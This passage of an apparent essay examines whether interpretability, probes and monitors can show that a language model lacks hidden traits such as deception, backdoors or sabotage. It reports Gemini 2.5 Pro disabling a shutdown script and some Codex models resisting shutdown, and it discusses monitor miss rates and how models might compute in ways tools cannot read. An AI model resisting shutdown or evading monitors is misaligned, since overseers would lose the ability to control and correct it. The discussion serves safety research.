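Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcripts but did not report intervening on its activations. A more direct test of unstated doubts would be to find the direction that distinguishes real systems from simulated ones on other tasks, then strengthen it just before the model decides whether to publish the package. If the model stopped more often than it did with random directions of the same strength, the representation would matter to its decision. If it carried on as before, the doubts might be present without influencing it, which would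 agree with the transcript experiments.

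## Showing that something is present and showing that it is absent

In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic knew what the model had done and looked for unstated doubts at particular points in a transcript. Before a release, a developer has to ask whether a model has a dangerous trait at all, including in situations nobody has tried. One confirmed case is enough to show that a trait is present. To show that it is absent, researchers have to rule out every mechanism that could produce it, on every input that could trigger it:

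present: mechanism s produces the trait on input x, for at least one s and one x

absent: no mechanism s produces the trait on any input x

Absence is easy to show when a computer can run every input, as it can for the modular addition network. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so developers can only test language models on a sample. If 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no deception, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have about 30,000 deceptive ones daily. The bound also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

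Interpretability could in principle do better than testing a sample of inputs, because a model's weights are the same for every input and must contain any backdoor, even one that nobody has triggered. An auditor who understood all the weights could find the backdoor without knowing its trigger. With only a partial understanding, the auditor is again relying on a sample, this time of the weights, and could miss it.

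### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden trait, such as a tendency to sabotage certain tasks. A detector examines part of the model on some inputs and finds nothing. How much this should reassure the developer depends on three numbers:

- c, the coverage: the probability that the trait, if it exists, shows up in what the detector examines
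- m, the miss rate: the probability that the detector overlooks a trait that does show up there
- f, the probability of a false alarm on a model without the trait.

If p is the developer's initial belief, Bayes' rule gives

P(trait | clean result) = p[1 − c(1 − m)] / (p[1 − c(1 − m)] + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If c = 50%, m = 20% and f = 1%, a model with the trait gets a clean result 60% of the time, and a model without it gets one 99% of the time. A clean result should therefore lower the developer's estimate of the probability that the model has the trait from 10% to 6.3%. An alarm would have been far more informative, raising the estimate to 82%, because alarms occur 40% of the time with the trait and only 1% of the time without it.

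| Coverage | Miss rate | Belief after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.2% |

At 50% coverage, even a detector that never misses leaves the belief at 5.3%, so running the same test more carefully helps little.

Nobody knows the coverage for a real language model, because there is no list of the places where a trait could be. The share of variance that an SAE or NLA reconstructs is no substitute, since a trait may lie in the part that isn't reconstructed. Researchers can estimate the miss rate by planting traits in models, but this takes many models. If a detector caught the planted trait in all 56 AuditBench models, and we treated them as independent random cases, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cases without a miss. Real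 traits might also be harder to find than planted ones.

### Why Nanda doubts that interpretability can certify a model

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rejects his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that view was that a deceptive AI can tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its own internal computation. Nanda objects that people who argue this way hold tests of behaviour to a strict standard but don't hold interpretability to the same one.

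Part of Nanda's reasoning is that SAEs and transcoders leave some of the activations unexplained, and that researchers may misread the features they do find. Networks also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned heuristics. Nanda guesses that an important capability such as deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. He also doesn't know whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling deception out.

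The miss rate is also hard to measure, because there is no ground truth for what a real model is computing and researchers have to rely on substitutes of varying quality. A capable model might even learn to compute in ways that particular tools can't read. This seems most likely if developers train the model against those tools, since training would then reward computation that they miss.

Looking for lies instead of deception in general might avoid much of this difficulty, but it would miss deception through true statements or silence, which people use and a model could too. To detect lies, researchers would have to read what a model believes and flag every statement that contradicts it. They would need to read beliefs about the model's own plans as reliably as beliefs about simple facts, such as the capital of France.

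Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to reach this for systems far more intelligent than people, unless there is a major breakthrough. He is less confident about how far research might eventually progress than about the faults of current methods. His expectation about future progress is a forecast, but his claim that current methods are flawed seems well supported by the evidence on incomplete circuits and unexplained error terms.

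### One layer among several

A method that can't certify a model may still catch some problems that other methods miss. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and recommended a portfolio of methods. Probes require little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

How much a probe adds to another monitor depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses 30% of dangerous actions, and a probe misses 40%. If their misses are independent and an alarm from either counts, together they miss 12%. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, the combined miss rate stays at 30%.

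To save money, a developer might run the expensive monitor only when the probe raises an alarm. This reduces false alarms, but the system catches a dangerous action only if both methods flag it. If the two methods miss actions independently, the system catches 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of dangerous actions, fewer than either method alone. The developer would therefore want to set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms from it.

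### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and some AI developers now include them in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases tend to present a model as safe because its developer can't find problems with it at deployment. They write that in aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because engineers reduced the risk of harm throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument.

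By this standard, "our tools found no sign of deception" is evidence without an argument. The developer would have to say which hazard the tools address, how it estimated their coverage and miss rate, and why planted traits are a fair substitute for real ones. It would also have to keep checking after release and consider whether training could have taught the model to evade the tools.

A narrower claim is easier to defend. For example, a developer might argue that if the model tried to copy its own weights out of a certain system, monitors would miss the attempt less than 1% of the time, and the system's permissions would limit the damage. The developer would not have to prove that the model would never try. Interpretability may also be more useful during development than at the end. If a developer uses it to trace a bad behaviour to faulty training data, they can correct the data. Feakins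 and colleagues want a safety case to record design decisions of this kind.

### Google DeepMind: proxy tasks and single incidents

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's team changed course. The team was disappointed with progress towards full reverse-engineering. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviours the team now cared about, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Models had also begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

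The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models, chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that reconstructed activations with less error, but it couldn't say how much the improvement mattered or how small the error needed to be. It learned much more from trying to use SAEs on tasks.

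Its main example of a good proxy task is Anthropic's experiment on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering raised the model's misalignment rate on existing tests from 0% to about 8%. The researchers derived the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They understood little about how the model recognised tests, but the experiment still showed that the 0% rate was misleading.

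The team also prefers goals that don't require proof of absence. When a model does something alarming, the team gathers evidence about whether the model was scheming or confused in that one episode. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

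This clears Gemini of scheming in one episode by showing that something else was present, a confusion that disappears when someone clarifies the prompt. It doesn't show that Gemini never schemes. The team adds that an outside group later found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisting shutdown even with the clarified prompt, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects more broadly that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on a metric, only work that improves the metric survives, whether or not it produces understanding. In the forum discussion of the team's post, one commenter doubted that Newton or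 Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

The pragmatic approach would look much worse if methods kept improving on proxy tasks without getting better at catching problems in deployed models. Developers could check this by recording which problems they first discovered some other way and whether their internal tools had given any warning.

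### Anthropic: monitoring and root causes

Lindsey gives a related reason for Anthropic's change of priorities. Developers currently catch many problems by reading what a model writes, including its chain of thought, but this method may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations without writing it out, monitors will have to read those activations.

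Anthropic's team works on monitoring and on finding the root causes of bad behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. It increasingly has to explain incidents to the public, including models' attempts to cover up disallowed actions. An explanation that convinces a researcher may not convince anyone else, so the team needs stronger evidence than a hunch about what the model was doing.

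However, the loss of readable reasoning also makes internal tools harder to check. The Gemini investigation was simple because the chain of thought suggested an explanation researchers could test. With less written reasoning, investigators would depend more on tools such as NLAs, which sometimes invent details, and would have less text to check them against. Anthropic's plan depends on activation monitors catching misbehaviour that text monitors miss, without too many false alarms. If text monitors found nearly everything that activation monitors did, even in models that write down little of their reasoning, the main reason for the shift would disappear.

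### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that fully understanding networks should remain a goal. He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment provides a little information and the programmer's overall picture can still be wrong. A proper debugger reveals many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also expects understanding to stay useful for longer, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. His position is the most relevant to showing absence, because a complete explanation of a network would include any hidden trait.

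Gao disputes that ambitious interpretability work lacks a way to measure progress. Causal scrubbing, for instance, replaces activations with others that should be equivalent according to an explanation. If the explanation is correct, the model should perform as well as before. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind that researchers can devise, which he takes to mean there is plenty of room for improvement. But a test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is better, so, as he acknowledges, researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

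According to one reply to Gao's post, models contain too much detail for humans to understand fully. A person might still be able to answer any particular question about a model, given time. To be certain of an answer, though, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again means showing that something is absent. Self-repair is an example of hidden structure that can invalidate an answer in practice.

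Researchers might find an explanation for each small region of the possible inputs but no single explanation for all of them. These local explanations would be enough to rule out a trait if the regions together covered every input, but proving that they did would be difficult.

Gao's proposed milestone is an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He hopes it would teach researchers how to produce an interpretable GPT-2. If researchers reached the milestone but the lessons didn't carry over to the larger model, or if auditors who had the explanation still missed planted traits, the case for full understanding would be much weaker. Failure to reach it soon would be less conclusive, because he describes the work as a big bet that might fail.

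### Amodei's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more specific target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025) describes the goal as reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. Amodei wrote that he was "very concerned" about deploying more powerful systems without better interpretability.

Anthropic could meet the detection target without being able to certify that a model is free of problems. If a model had 20 serious problems and Anthropic found 18, it would have found most of them, but the two it missed might be the worst. Checking whether Anthropic has met the target also requires a total, and nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers could estimate the total by planting problems for auditors who don't know what they are looking for, and by counting the problems discovered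 after release.

In an October 2026 entry in its safety roadmap, Anthropic says interpretability methods have become an important part of how it assesses alignment, which is a sign of progress. But this doesn't show that the methods are reliable, and in the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic used its internal tools to explain what had already happened. If auditors in late 2027 still miss most planted problems, or find them mainly by searching training data and transcripts, Anthropic will not have met the target through interpretability.

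### The case against working from the bottom up

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability's starting point. They argue that AI models are complex systems, which scientists usually study at a higher level, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following each molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. An explanation that short would have to omit unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

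They also point to past findings that held up poorly under further testing. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomised parts of the network. In BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron showed a convincing pattern, which vanished when researchers used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind spent months finding components involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

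The argument about unusual cases is a strong objection to proving absence with a short explanation. It is a weaker objection to narrower work, because one behaviour can have a short explanation even in an enormous model. Interpretability's record has also improved since May 2025, when Hendrycks and Hiscott called its returns "roughly nonexistent". NLAs have helped Anthropic find faulty training data, though this is closer to reading a model's overall state than to tracing its circuits.

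They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change a model's characteristics. In practice this overlaps heavily with the probes and steering that Google DeepMind's team now favours. It has the same difficulty showing that something is absent, because its detectors also miss some cases and have limited coverage.

Their view would be hard to defend if researchers could use circuits to predict rare failures of large models before anyone had observed them. The clearest example so far is a small one, in which Gao and colleagues used a bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict errors on long lists.

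### Research by AI agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that AI agents can already carry out audits. Nanda is unsure what would happen if very capable AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of research. They might find better methods, or inspect every feature in a dictionary.

If an agent needs a minute to examine a feature, 1,000 agents could examine a million features in about 17 hours. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they would produce about 1,000 false alarms for someone to check. But a trait might depend on a combination of features, and the same agents would need about 950 years to examine every pair at the same rate. If the agents are all copies of one model, they may also overlook the same things, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

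*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train a model specifically for this work. Transluce would train it using many experiments on another model and oversight tasks whose answers a computer can verify. It would then answer questions such as whether the other model has an objective it wouldn't disclose when asked. Steinhardt wants it to turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data that meet the criterion, in a way that people can "justifiably trust".

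This plan seems better suited to showing that something is present than to showing that it is absent. If the oversight model claims that another model deliberately underperforms in some situation, it can produce an example, and people can check it without trusting the oversight model. If it finds no example, people have nothing comparable to check and would have to rely on its miss rate and coverage, and on its honesty if it might have hidden aims. Better search would lower the developer's belief, moving it further down the table, perhaps a long way, but the reasoning would be the same.

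Agents could change the limit itself by producing proofs. A proof that a network never does a certain thing covers every input, and a simple program can check it even if nobody trusts the system that wrote it. The compact proofs for small transformers are early examples, but they become much weaker as networks get deeper. A proof also needs an exact statement of what it rules out. We can write such a statement for a network never outputting a certain token on a defined set of inputs, but nobody has yet defined deception precisely enough for a proof checker to use.
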